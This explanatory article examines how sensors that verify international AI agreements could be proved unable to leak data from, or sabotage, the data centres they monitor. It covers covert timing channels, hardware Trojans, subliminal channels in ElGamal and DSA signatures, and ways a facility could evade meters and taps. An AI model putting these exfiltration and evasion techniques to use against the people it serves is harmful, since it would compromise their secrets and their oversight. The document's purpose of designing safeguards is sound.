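# Proving that a verification sensor cannot leak data or sabotage the facility it monitors

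## What is a verification sensor, and why would the monitored party fear it?

A verification sensor is a measuring device, placed in or at one party's facility, that gives another party evidence, usually about whether the first party is keeping an agreement. The prover is the party that owns the facility and wants to show its compliance. The verifier is the party that relies on the sensor to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, took both names from computer security. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. Writers on nuclear inspection usually call them the host and the inspector.

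A prover that accepts such a sensor lets in a machine that a rival relies on and may have built. The prover will want proof that the machine cannot leak secrets or harm the systems around it. Whether anyone can give that proof depends on physics, mathematics and manufacturing as much as on diplomacy. To answer that question, we first need to know what the devices are and what they touch.

### Why an agreement on AI might need sensors

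Two states might agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size, or that each will test its most capable models for particular dangers before releasing them widely. Both rules concern computations, which leave little trace outside the building where they happen. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but not which programs its chips are running. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states cannot reliably learn such details about one another from a distance, so the state being checked (the prover) has to take part in the checking. Under some agreements, each state would be both prover and verifier, the party that checks.

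According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the presidents of the United States and China reached an understanding on human control of military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The AI chips could in principle supply the evidence themselves, through security features that record what they have run. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's features would withstand a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. Switching to more secure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices that a data centre can fit to the chips it already owns avoid much of that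 cost, and their designers can put security ahead of speed. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort might make it possible. One scheme they consider workable includes purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres.

### Three devices and what each one touches

A clamp-on power meter has a ring that closes around a supply cable. The current in the cable produces a magnetic field, which the ring turns into a small signal. The meter calculates the current from that signal and combines it with the voltage to get the power. The ring does not have to touch bare metal, and none of the data centre's files or messages pass through it.

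A verifier would compare the readings with the prover's account of its work. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for chips that draw more power than the declared work needs. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it to be difficult to judge what chips are doing from power use alone, assuming the cheat is a well-resourced state. Temporary access to the prover's code would help by showing the verifier what honest readings look like, but it would give up some of the secrecy that made a meter attractive.

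A network tap copies the data that pass along a communication link. On an optical fibre, the tap can be passive, using an unpowered splitter to send part of the light on to its destination and part down a second fibre to the verifier's equipment. The prover's signal arrives slightly dimmer and otherwise unchanged, but the verifier's equipment receives a copy of everything that crossed the link.

The splitter is very simple, but the equipment behind it has to be more complex to handle the volume of traffic. Baker and colleagues estimate that traffic between AI servers runs at around 100 gigabytes per second for each tap, and traffic between individual chips at closer to a terabyte per second. At those rates, a one-terabyte drive fills in ten seconds at most. A tap therefore has to sample the traffic at random or process it on the spot, and both require electronics with access to the prover's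 traffic.

An in-line gateway sits in the path of the traffic, and nothing reaches the other side unless the gateway sends it on. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose one for every link between a data centre and the outside world. Their gateway rewrites the parts of each packet in which someone could hide a message, and it computes a hash of the contents for the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint that lets the verifier check later whether the prover has produced the same data, without including the data itself. The gateway would usually sit just inside the point where the facility removes the encryption used on the public internet, so it would handle readable text. Even a single typical link would bring it millions of packets per second.

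A verifier that wants better evidence has to ask for a device that is more dangerous to the monitored party. The meter reads a by-product of the computing, the tap receives a copy of the data, and the gateway holds the only original.

### What the prover fears

Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, someone could design network taps or analog sensors (power meters, for example) with hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose precautions such as shared open designs and physical scanning, but expect these to be challenging.

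Espionage here means exfiltration, the movement of information out of the facility beyond what the parties agreed. An AI company's secrets include its models' weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model), its algorithms, its training data and what its customers type. A state that uses AI in its armed forces or intelligence services has more to lose. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that future agreements will have to cover even these uses, because states care about them most.

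Someone could steal data with a sensor by adding a radio or a hidden memory to it. A less obvious method is a covert channel, which is any path that carries information when it isn't meant to or isn't allowed to. For example, suppose a sensor sends one reading every minute. It could send the reading a few thousandths of a second early to signal a 0 and a few thousandths late to signal a 1. Every reading would still be correct, but the timing would carry a second message. At one bit per minute, this is far too slow to steal a large model, but a sensor that had obtained a 256-bit encryption key could send the whole key in a little over four hours.

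Provers can also use covert channels. Cankaya and colleagues worry that a prover could run forbidden work and smuggle out the results inside permitted traffic, for instance in the padding bytes that bring a short packet up to the minimum length. They therefore require a gateway that prevents the prover from hiding significant amounts of information in the traffic and does not let the verifier extract the prover's secrets from the device.

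Sabotage means using the sensor to disrupt, damage, control or break into the system it monitors. The gateway offers the most scope for this, because if it stops, a data centre with no other route to the outside can't serve its customers. The danger is greater if the verifier can reach many devices at once, which is one reason Baker and colleagues would often keep the devices off the internet. A clamp meter can do harm in far fewer ways, though it still brings foreign electronics into the room.

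The sabotage could be built into the hardware from the start through a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip or circuit board. For example, a gateway's chip could contain a small extra circuit that compares each passing packet with one long number. The gateway could work normally for years, until someone sends the data centre an ordinary-looking request containing that number and the circuit shuts the gateway down. An inspector who tested the device for a month would find nothing wrong, because the chance of sending the right number by accident is negligible.

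Much research on Trojans assumes that a trustworthy firm designed the chip and an untrustworthy factory altered it. Baker and colleagues observe that between rival states, the designer is also suspect. The prover then has to establish both that the chip matches its design and that the design contains no back door.

### What the verifier fears

The sensor runs on the prover's electricity, in a building staffed by the prover's employees. A prover that wants to cheat therefore has many opportunities to interfere with it.

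Some ways to cheat the sensors need no electronics. A prover could run a second power cable outside the ring of the clamp meter. It could also pass a wire through the ring with current flowing the opposite way, so that the two magnetic fields partly cancel and the meter reads low. To avoid the tap, it could route a fibre around it. A more skilled prover could open the device and change its software, or replace it with a copy that sends last month's readings.

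The verifier therefore wants a sealed case that shows any attempt to open it, and a secret key inside that the device uses to sign its readings so that nobody else can forge them. The verifier also needs some control over the room. The design of Cankaya and colleagues works only if physical monitoring of the facility ensures that all traffic goes through the gateway, and they leave the problem of how to do that monitoring to others.

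### Why the remedies conflict

Each party's wishes are reasonable, but granting most of them makes the other party's position worse. If the verifier builds the meters at home and ships them sealed, it can believe the readings, but the prover has a rival's device on its power supply that it can't see inside. Letting the prover build the meters would remove most of its reason to fear them, but the verifier would then have little reason to believe the readings.

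Visually inspecting the inside of the device's case will not reveal an altered chip. A thorough check requires removing the chip's layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the prover can check a sample of the devices this way but never the ones it installs. Gentler examinations leave the device working, but a prover that has a meter on its workbench for a week has an opportunity to alter it. Whoever builds the device, or is the last to handle it without the other party watching, could have changed it.

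The verifier needs to keep the secret key in a part of the device that the prover cannot read, but the prover objects to any such part because something could be hidden there. The risk remains even if each state is both verifier and prover, because a state that planted a Trojan would know its trigger and could leave the extra circuit out of the units in its own data centres.

A neutral manufacturer would help only if each side believed that the other had not infiltrated it. Cankaya and colleagues think it is difficult to get both sides to trust even a single hardware component. They cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single method of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nuclear arms controllers faced the same conflict earlier and named its two halves certification, which satisfies the prover that a device is safe and leaks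 nothing, and authentication, which satisfies the verifier that its output is genuine.

In computer security, the trusted computing base of a security claim is the set of parts that must behave correctly for the claim to hold. Suppose the claim is that only one number an hour leaves the meter. If the meter sends the number over a network, the claim depends on the meter's processor, its software and everything else on board that could transmit. If the meter instead has a dial and no transmitter, and a person copies the reading onto a card, the claim depends mainly on there being no transmitter and on the guard who checks the card at the door.

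The larger the trusted computing base, the more places there are for a mistake or a trick. Baker and colleagues give the example of the Linux operating system, which has millions of lines of code and in which people found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in recent years, even after decades of scrutiny. If a sensor's trusted computing base includes a full copy of Linux, the prover has to trust all of that code.

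The prover and the verifier also make different claims about the same device, so each has its own trusted computing base, the set of parts it relies on. Cankaya and colleagues mark the two sets in different colours in the drawings of their gateway. They aim for a device in which the prover and the verifier never rely on the same processor.

How much proof the prover needs also depends on the kind of opponent it expects. Cryptographers use the term covert adversary for a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it (the term is unrelated to covert channels). Suppose a verifier delivers 1,000 meters, and the prover picks 50 at random and takes them apart thoroughly enough to find any alteration. If the verifier has doctored 100 of the meters, the prover has a more than 99 per cent chance of catching it, and a covert adversary with a treaty and a reputation to lose would not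 take that risk. If the verifier has doctored only one, the chance is 5 per cent, which some states might accept.

The assumption is more plausible for spying than for sabotage. A spy usually wants to keep using the sensor, and can't if the prover finds the Trojan. A state on the brink of war may want to disable its rival's data centres just once, at a time it chooses, and may not care who later works out how it did so.

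## What exactly would have to be proved?

The claim that a sensor "is safe" is too vague to prove. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) split the task of proving a system secure into four stages: finding out what security the people involved need, writing that need as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Baker and colleagues, for example, want verification to protect models, data and code from theft, which is a need but not yet a formal requirement. Only the last stage is purely mathematical, and even a flawless proof would not reveal a mistake in the first three.

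The prover needs one requirement for exfiltration and another for sabotage.

### A definition of "no leak"

Goguen and Meseguer addressed the problem of leaks with a property they named noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

To make this exact, they treat the system as a machine that starts in a fixed state, takes commands from its users one at a time, and shows each user an output. Take any sequence of commands, *w*, and cross out every command that came from group A. Call the shortened sequence *p(w)*. Group A does not interfere with group B if, for every possible *w* and every user *b* in group B:

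output to *b* after *w* = output to *b* after *p(w)*

Members of group B see exactly what they would have seen if group A had never used the machine. This definition also covers systems with manual parts, so the "machine" could include a guard who carries a card with the day's reading out of the building.

For a sensor, group A is the facility and group B is the verifier. A power meter that met this definition would be useless, because its readings have to change with what the facility does. Goguen and Meseguer therefore also describe a weaker requirement, channel control, under which two groups may communicate only through a named channel. For the meter, that channel is the agreed reading. The prover must then show that whenever two histories of the facility would produce the same honest readings, the verifier receives exactly the same data at the same times, even if the encryption keys,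 models and customer messages differ.

This claim does not cover what the verifier can work out from honest readings, such as when a training run began. Goguen and Meseguer set aside that kind of inference from permitted information.

Because the definition compares histories, a leak can be invisible to someone who watches only one of them. If a meter leaks one bit of a key by sending a reading slightly early or late, each message looks normal. The leak is that the message would have arrived at a different time if the key had been different. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that a list of forbidden behaviours cannot capture security.

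The same work warns that security properties are often lost as engineers turn a specification, step by step, into a working system. For example, a specification might require the meter to send one reading each second, without fixing when in that second. A chip that picks the moment at random meets this specification, but so does one that picks it according to the key and so leaks information about the key. The specification has to fix the moment for a proof about it to cover timing.

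### Leakage measured in bits

Many useful devices cannot achieve zero leakage. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that nobody can completely eliminate covert channels from many practical high-security systems, because reliability and speed depend on signals that could also carry a message. The prover can instead ask for a limit of *k* bits on what the verifier learns beyond the agreed output. Noninterference is the special case where *k* is zero, as *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) points out.

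A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so *k* bits can distinguish 2^*k* possibilities. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) gives a rule for deterministic devices, whose inputs determine their outputs. The largest possible leak, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs the observer could see. If the observer can also choose the device's settings, we count the outputs under the settings that allow the most.

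A 12-bit reading can take 4,096 values, so it can carry at most log₂(4,096) = 12 bits. The count has to include everything the verifier can observe. If the meter could also send each reading at any of 16 distinguishable moments, the verifier could see 65,536 combinations of value and time, and the limit would rise to 16 bits. Random noise in the device can lower the limit but never raise it.

The limit holds for any secret, even one only indirectly related to what the device measures. The prover therefore does not need to guess which secret a thief wants or how the device might have obtained it.

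Mestel measures a leak by how much it improves the observer's chance of guessing the whole secret in one try. Each leaked bit can at most double that chance. Someone who has learned 12 bits about a random 256-bit key has, at best, one chance in 2^244 of guessing it, so the guess is still almost certain to fail.

An older measure, the average number of bits leaked, can be badly misleading. Mestel repeats an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which a system reveals its entire secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. On average, seven-eighths of the observer's uncertainty remains, but if the secret is a key, a thief still gets all of it one time in eight. A treaty that limited only average leakage would allow such a device.

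### What a power meter could carry

The guarantee of "at most *k* further bits" assumes that the agreed readings are genuine. A meter with a hardware Trojan could replace them with stolen data. If the prover cannot rule that out, it has to count the whole agreed output as a possible leak, plus the *k* further bits.

A meter that sends only one 12-bit reading each second can carry 12 bits per second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds, and sending a one-terabyte model, which contains 8 trillion bits, would take about 21,000 years. If the meter instead sends only an 8-bit average once an hour, it can carry 192 bits a day. The table also includes a device that gives only a daily verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant".

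| Agreed output | Most it can carry | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-bit reading every second | 12 bits per second | 21 seconds | 21,000 years |
| 8-bit average every hour | 192 bits per day | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| Yes-or-no verdict every day | 1 bit per day | 256 days | 22 billion years |

These figures are upper limits. If a meter filled every reading with stolen data, its readings would not match the actual power supply, and the prover could notice by comparing them with its own meter's.

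A rate limit can therefore protect a model's weights while failing to protect a key. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) draws the same distinction. Security fails in a fixed-source system if a small, fixed amount of information escapes, and in a continuous-source system only if information escapes at a high enough rate for long enough. A data centre is both, because it holds large models and short keys. The keys may also be more valuable to an attacker, since someone with the right key might be able to copy the model by a much faster route.

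A thief needs only part of the key. Once 200 of its 256 bits have leaked, 2^56 possibilities remain, few enough for a large computer to try them all. The one-second meter could send those 200 bits in 17 seconds.

The prover could change its keys often. With the hourly meter, a key that lasts 12 hours could leak at most 96 bits while in use, and the remaining 160 are far too many to search. This protects anything that only a current key can open. But a Trojan with some memory could keep sending an old key after the prover had replaced it, and anyone who had recorded messages encrypted with that key could then read them.

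Even the weights are less safe when there are many meters. A thousand meters, each sending a different part of a one-terabyte model at 12 bits per second, could send the whole model in 21 years. Checking each device separately can also miss a leak split between two of them. One device could send random numbers and another the same numbers combined with a secret. Either stream alone would look like noise, but someone with both could recover the secret. The limit therefore has to apply to all of the verifier's devices at a site taken together.

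Engineers usually describe a channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably over the long run. Moskowitz and Kang show why capacity is a poor guide for short secrets. They imagine a channel that takes one tick to send its first bit, two ticks for the second, four for the third and so on. Its average rate falls towards zero, so its capacity is zero, but it can send any four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. Another of their channels sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards, and its capacity is also zero.

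Mestel proves that for deterministic devices with a limited number of internal states, the total leak always grows either in proportion to elapsed time or only with its logarithm. Mestel calls logarithmic growth safe and proportional growth dangerous. Moskowitz and Kang's slowing channel is logarithmic. At one tick per second, it could not deliver a 256-bit key in any useful time, but it could deliver a four-bit message in about 15 seconds. Whether logarithmic growth is safe therefore depends on how short the secret is.

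Moskowitz and Kang propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. It sets how many bits may escape, in how much time, and how accurately. For a sensor, an agreement could cap the number of bits that escape in any 24 hours and over the device's whole life.

### A definition of "no sabotage"

The prover's other claim is that nothing the verifier sends to the sensor, or has built into it, changes how the facility behaves. Part of this claim is the noninterference property with groups A and B swapped. The verifier is now group A, the facility's own machines are group B, and crossing out everything the verifier sent must make no difference to those machines.

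The classic model of this kind of protection comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by Kenneth Biba for the US Air Force. A system has integrity, in Biba's sense, if it performs as its creator intended, and he calls improper changes to it "sabotage". He gives every program and file an integrity level, which expresses how far people can trust it. Under the strictest version of the model, a program may read only from sources at least as trustworthy as itself, and may change only things no more trustworthy than itself.

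Biba's rules stop information from flowing up from doubtful sources to trusted ones, just as the military secrecy rules stop it from flowing down from secret files to less secret ones. Biba proves that no chain of reading and writing, however long, can get around his rules.

The chains matter because sabotage can be indirect. The MITRE report compares a direct attack to a knife attack and an indirect one to poisoning the victim's food. A meter might sabotage the facility directly by sending a shutdown command to the cooling system. It might also do so indirectly if the facility's engineers began using its readings to set the cooling, because a false reading could then overheat the building. A prover that followed Biba's rules would never use the verifier's meter for its own operations.

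Neither model covers everything the prover fears. Noninterference restricts the effects of what the verifier sends, but a device could also do harm on a preset date without receiving anything. Biba's model protects programs from later corruption, but it assumes that someone has already established that each program behaves properly at the start. To cover what the verifier has built into the sensor, the claim has to be that the facility behaves identically with and without it, apart from a short list of agreed effects, such as the slightly dimmer signal that an optical splitter causes.

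An in-line gateway changes traffic on purpose, so it cannot be proved to have no effect. Instead, the proof would have to show that the gateway rewrites only specified parts of a packet, sends on everything else unchanged, and stays within a maximum delay. A gateway that has stopped working fails these requirements even if it has altered nothing.

Rate limits help much less against sabotage than against theft. If the means of attack are already inside the device, the verifier can trigger the attack with a single bit. A connection that let in one bit per day would be too slow for almost anything else, but it would still let the verifier choose the day of the attack.

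The prover might therefore want to block all incoming signals, but that would also block acknowledgements, the short replies that confirm that a message has arrived. As Moskowitz and Kang discuss, a sender cannot tell whether its data was lost unless it gets acknowledgements, but the receiver can send hidden information by varying when it replies. Waiting for the verifier's acknowledgements would give the meter an incoming path. If the meter does not wait for them, it may lose readings without noticing, and the verifier might suspect that the prover had deleted the missing readings.

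Another difference is that a program cannot leak a secret without reading it first, but it can corrupt a system without reading anything (*Integrity*, Purdue University lecture notes on Biba's model). Keeping secrets away from a sensor therefore helps against espionage but does little against sabotage, since a meter with no access to files or keys could still start a fire.

### Why a proof needs a model

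One example is enough to prove that a covert channel exists, but to prove that none exists, the prover has to rule out every physical path by which the device could affect anything the verifier can observe. The prover cannot be certain that any list of these paths is complete.

Carrara's (2016) thesis sorts covert channels between computers with no electronic connection by the physical medium that carries the message: sound, light, vibration in the ground, magnetism, heat or radio. These computers are physically unmodified, so a device built for spying could presumably do better.

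Goguen and Meseguer's definition leaves this difficulty out. In their model, one mathematical function contains everything that a user sees. They say that users can presumably get information in other ways, outside the system, which they do not try to describe. If the function for a power meter lists only the messages on its data cable, someone could correctly prove noninterference for a meter that broadcasts keys by radio, because the model omits the radio.

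Any proof about a real device is therefore conditional. It has the form "if the device and its surroundings match this model, the verifier learns at most *k* further bits". For a power meter, the conditions might include:

- the chip inside contains the circuit in the published design and no other
- the data cable is the meter's only electrical connection to the verifier's equipment
- the case blocks radio, sound and light to a stated degree
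- nobody working for the verifier can get within a stated distance of the case

Mathematics cannot show that any of these conditions hold. That takes inspectors, instruments and guards. Machine-checked proofs, in which a computer verifies every step, can rule out errors in reasoning about the model, but they cannot show that the model is accurate. Physics can help with the conditions about the sensor's surroundings. For instance, the Shannon-Hartley formula gives the most information a noisy signal could carry, whatever code it uses.

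The proof would have to cover the device's surroundings as well as the device. The same meter might leak nothing useful in the middle of a large, guarded site but a great deal in a building that shares a wall with the verifier's office. If the prover moves the meter, or the verifier rents the office next door, the old proof no longer describes the meter's actual surroundings, even though its mathematics is still valid.

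### Proofs, measured bounds and deterrents

The word "proof" in negotiations is likely to cover three grades of assurance.

A proof, in the strict sense, shows that a conclusion follows from a model of the device for every possible input, including triggers that no tester would have thought of. The conclusion applies to the device itself only to the extent that the model matches it.

A measured bound is a limit established with instruments. For example, an engineer might measure a meter's radio emissions and calculate that a receiver at the fence could pick up at most one bit per hour. That bound could fail later if the meter contains a hidden switch, a secret function that stays inactive during the test and transmits more strongly once triggered. If the engineer instead measures how much a metal enclosure weakens any signal, and limits the power available inside it, the result applies to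 whatever the meter does later.

Taking apart 50 of 1,000 meters is a deterrent, which makes cheating risky but not impossible. The prover learns little from it about the particular meter on its power cable, and it works only against a covert adversary. Carrara and Adams suggest a measure that suits deterrence, a channel's steganographic capacity, which is how much the channel can carry before anyone detects it. They argue that this is the important quantity for short secrets. If a meter could send 300 bits before its readings looked suspicious, detection would come too late to protect a 256-bit key.

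In practice, a prover will have a mixture of proof, measurement and sampling, and its overall assurance can be weaker than the strongest of these. Suppose mathematicians prove that a meter's design sends 12 bits per second and nothing else, engineers measure the shielding of its case, and inspectors take apart 50 of the 1,000 meters to check that they match the design. This is strong evidence against an accidental manufacturing flaw, which would probably affect most of the meters. But the proof is of little use if the verifier has planted a Trojan in a single meter, because that meter no longer follows the design. The prover is left with the measured shielding and a 5 per cent chance that the altered meter was among those inspected.

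The prover can make its task easier by choosing a claim that depends less on the chip. For example, if a meter has no data cable and someone copies its 8-bit reading onto a card once an hour, at most 192 bits can leave each day, even when every chip in the shipment contains a Trojan. That limit depends only on the shielding and on the card carrying nothing but the number.

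## Can the agreed readings carry secrets?

A guard can check that a card carries one number and nothing else. But the verifier may not trust the prover's guard to write down the right number, so it will usually want the sensor to sign each reading with its secret key. Anyone can check the resulting digital signature, but it adds hundreds of bits to the message, and the prover cannot tell whether those bits also encode secrets.

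Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, discovered this problem while studying sensors for arms control. He used the term "subliminal channel" for a covert channel inside a message that looks valid and complete.

### The missile silos

In 1978 the United States considered a scheme to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons, *The history of subliminal channels*, 1998). There would be 100 missiles, according to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*. Giant trucks would move the missiles between silos at random, and nobody watching could tell whether a truck was loaded. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a single bit, meaning "missile" or "no missile", and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. Only the Americans would know which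 sensor was in which silo (Schmeh, *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, 2018).

The scheme protected the missiles because a surprise attack would have had to destroy all 1,000 silos. But ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so a sensor that hid ten bits in its message could identify its silo. According to Schmeh, the National Security Agency accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States eventually dropped the plan because of its cost.

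Some of this history is uncertain. One of Schmeh's readers doubted the background, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. American planners did study a similar scheme for the MX, and *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) mentions a version with 310 missiles and 5,800 shelters. The signatures have the same weakness with either missile.

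### How a signature can hide a message

The obvious defence is for the prover to read every message before it leaves. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a system in which the prover holds a key that can decrypt the sensor's messages but not forge them.

This check fails if two different encrypted texts both decrypt to "missile". The sensor can send the first to signal a hidden 0 or the second to signal a hidden 1. The prover decrypts either one and finds the message it expected, but the verifier knows both encryption keys and can tell which one the sensor used.

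In this early version, each hidden bit made the messages easier to forge. In Simmons's example, a 48-bit message is followed by 16 zeros, which the receiver checks to judge whether the message is genuine. A forger would have one chance in 65,536 of producing a message the receiver would accept. If the sensor used ten of those 16 bits to hide information, the forger's chance would rise to one in 64.

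Newer signature schemes removed this cost. Many of them need a fresh random number for each signature, and any suitable number produces a valid one. Simmons showed how to exploit this in a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. The signer publishes a prime number *p*, a base *g* and a public key *k* = *g*^*u* mod *p*, where *u* is the secret key and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. To sign a message *m*, the signer takes these steps:

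1. Pick a random number *r* that has no factor in common with *p* − 1.
2. Compute *x* = *g*^*r* mod *p*.
3. Find the number *y* for which *m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).
4. Send *m* with the signature (*x*, *y*).

Anyone can check the signature by confirming that *k*^*x* × *x*^*y* = *g*^*m* mod *p*. To leak data, a sensor changes only the first step, using its hidden message as *r*. Anyone who knows *u* can then recover the message by solving the equation in step 3 for *r*.

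For example, let *p* = 23, *g* = 5 and *u* = 8, so the public key is 16. The sensor wants to send the open message 1, for "missile", and the hidden number 7. It sends *x* = 17 and *y* = 9. The prover finds that both sides of the check equal 5 and approves the message. The verifier solves 1 = 8 × 17 + 9*r* mod 22 and gets *r* = 7. Even with numbers this small, ten values of *r* would give valid signatures. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, and Simmons calculated that the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

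The prover cannot solve the problem by demanding to see *r*, because anyone who knows *r* can use the same equation to find *u* and could then forge readings.

Keeping *u* from the verifier does not close the channel either. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a slower method that uses the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American standard that also needs a random number. The verifier decides in advance which ten bits of the signature will carry the hidden message. The device tries random numbers until those bits match the message, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The verifier then reads the message from the signature. Each further bit doubles the number of attempts, so hiding 40 bits this way would take about a trillion.

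*Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) concluded that the DSA was the best setting for hidden messages yet found. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. The prover therefore has to count the signature as part of the sensor's output. The hourly meter that needed 32 readings to leak a 256-bit key would need only two if it could also hide 200 bits in each signature.

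### Removing the free choice

A subliminal channel needs something the device can choose freely, so the simplest remedy is a scheme with exactly one valid signature for each message. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA, which does not need a random number in its basic form. But many modern versions add one, which would reopen the channel.

The prover must also be able to confirm that the device had no choice in its output. A DSA device could calculate its "random" number from the message by a fixed rule, but the prover would need the secret key to check that the device had followed the rule.

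Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed a remedy that keeps the random number but takes control of it away from the sensor. The prover acts as an active warden, which intervenes in the messages as well as reading them. In simplified form, the sensor and the prover produce each signature as follows:

1. The sensor picks a number and sends the prover a commitment, an encrypted version that hides the number but prevents the sensor from changing it later.
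2. The prover picks its own number at random and sends it to the sensor.
3. The sensor multiplies the two numbers, uses the product in the signature, and reveals its own number.
4. The prover checks the commitment and the signature before sending the message on.

The sensor has to fix its number before it sees the prover's, so the product is random no matter how the sensor chose. If the sensor saw the prover's number first, it could choose its own number to control the product. Unlike ElGamal's scheme, the one Desmedt adapted remains secure when the prover knows the random number.

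Cankaya and colleagues use the same idea, which they call a coin-flip protocol, in their gateway for AI data centres. Some fields in network packets must be unpredictable because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. The prover and the verifier each supply a device that generates numbers. Both devices commit to their numbers before either reveals them, so neither party controls the result.

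Desmedt acknowledges that some leaks remain. The sensor could hide information in its public key, though it publishes the key only once. It could also leak one bit by not finishing a signature, but the prover would see the failure and the verifier could not be sure who had caused it.

Refusals become more dangerous if the sensor can claim a fault and restart. In Desmedt's protocol the sensor sees the product first, so each restart gives it another chance to get a number with chosen bits. Fixing ten bits would take about 1,000 restarts, which the prover would surely notice. Fixing one bit would take only one restart on average, so an agreement should limit restarts or give the prover a right to investigate them.

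If an output does not depend on a secret, the prover can check it by recalculating it. For example, the prover can recalculate a hash because it already has the data, and the same data always gives the same hash. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, an optical splitter gives the prover a copy of every hash on its way to the verifier, so the prover would discover a false hash only after the verifier had received it. A typical hash is 256 bits long, so a single false one could contain a whole encryption key. To prevent this leak, the prover would have to hold back each hash until it had checked it.

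### Hiding bits in measurement error

Recalculation works less well for physical measurements, because two working meters on the same cable will rarely agree exactly. Suppose the prover's and verifier's meters can differ by half a per cent of the full scale, which is about 20 steps in either direction on a 12-bit scale. If the verifier's meter were rigged, it could report any of about 40 values and still agree with the prover's meter to within this margin. That would hide about five bits in each reading, so at one reading per second the meter could leak a 256-bit key in less than a minute.

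The parties can remove most of this freedom by rounding the reading to steps much larger than the error. Some will remain, because when the true value is near the boundary between two steps, the meter can still report either.

The verifier has a similar problem with the prover's own data. Cankaya and colleagues note that outgoing traffic may include details such as chip temperatures and fan speeds, which nobody can recalculate afterwards. Their gateway does not remove this information, and they rely on the agreement's rules to limit how much of it can leave.

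### What honest readings reveal

Even a meter with no hidden functions can reveal things the prover would rather keep secret. Suppose a site's power use rises by 14 megawatts and stays there for 60 days. If the verifier assumes that each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts and performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, it can estimate that about 10,000 chips performed a total of about 2 × 10^25 operations.

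Training a common type of language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of a word) in the training data. If the verifier learned from another source that the training data contained 15 trillion tokens, it could estimate that the model had about 230 billion parameters. Each assumption could easily be far off, but a rival might still find the estimate useful.

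The prover cannot object to everything the readings reveal. If an agreement limits the size of training runs, a meter that did not report the number of operations would be useless.

Nobody yet knows exactly how much a power reading would reveal about an AI workload. Baker and colleagues list this among the open research problems, because the verifier needs to know how much power a declared workload should use. Progress would help the verifier catch cheating, but also extract secrets. The verifier can keep old readings and analyse them again with better methods, so the prover has to consider what they might reveal in ten years as well as today.

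Network traffic can reveal information even if the verifier never sees its contents. Cankaya and colleagues explain that AI companies often send a chatbot's answer one token at a time, each in its own package with about 200 bytes of extra text. If the verifier received a separate hash for each package, it could count the tokens in an answer and see how quickly the model produced them. One hash for all the traffic in a fixed period would avoid this, but the verifier would have to request all the data from that period to check any part of it.

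### Guessing what is behind a hash

A hash lets anyone test a guess about the original data, even though it does not contain that data. Patton and Podvig imagine a state that promises to keep 200 of its 300 missile silos empty. The state wants to commit to a secret list of the empty silos, so that it can later reveal one entry and show that the entry hasn't changed.

If it published a hash of each empty silo's name, anyone could identify every empty silo in less than a second by hashing the names of all 300 silos, which are public, and comparing the results with the published hashes.

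Patton and Podvig therefore add a different secret random number to each name before hashing it. An observer can no longer test a guess by hashing the name alone, and opening one entry does not expose the others. When the state reveals a name and its number, anyone can hash them together and check that the result matches the published hash.

The random number has to be long. The one in Patton and Podvig's example has ten digits, so an attacker would have to test 300 names with ten billion numbers each, or three trillion combinations. A modern graphics card can compute more than ten billion of these hashes per second, so it could try them all in about five minutes. A 128-bit random number would make the search infeasible. The example also shortens each hash to eight characters. In real use the state would have to publish the full hash, because otherwise it could search for a different silo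 and number that produced the same eight characters, and so change its list after publishing it.

The same attack works on a sensor's output. A 12-bit power reading has only 4,096 possible values, so a plain hash does not hide it. A long document is much harder to guess, but a verifier that already had a copy could use a plain hash to confirm that the document had passed through the data centre.

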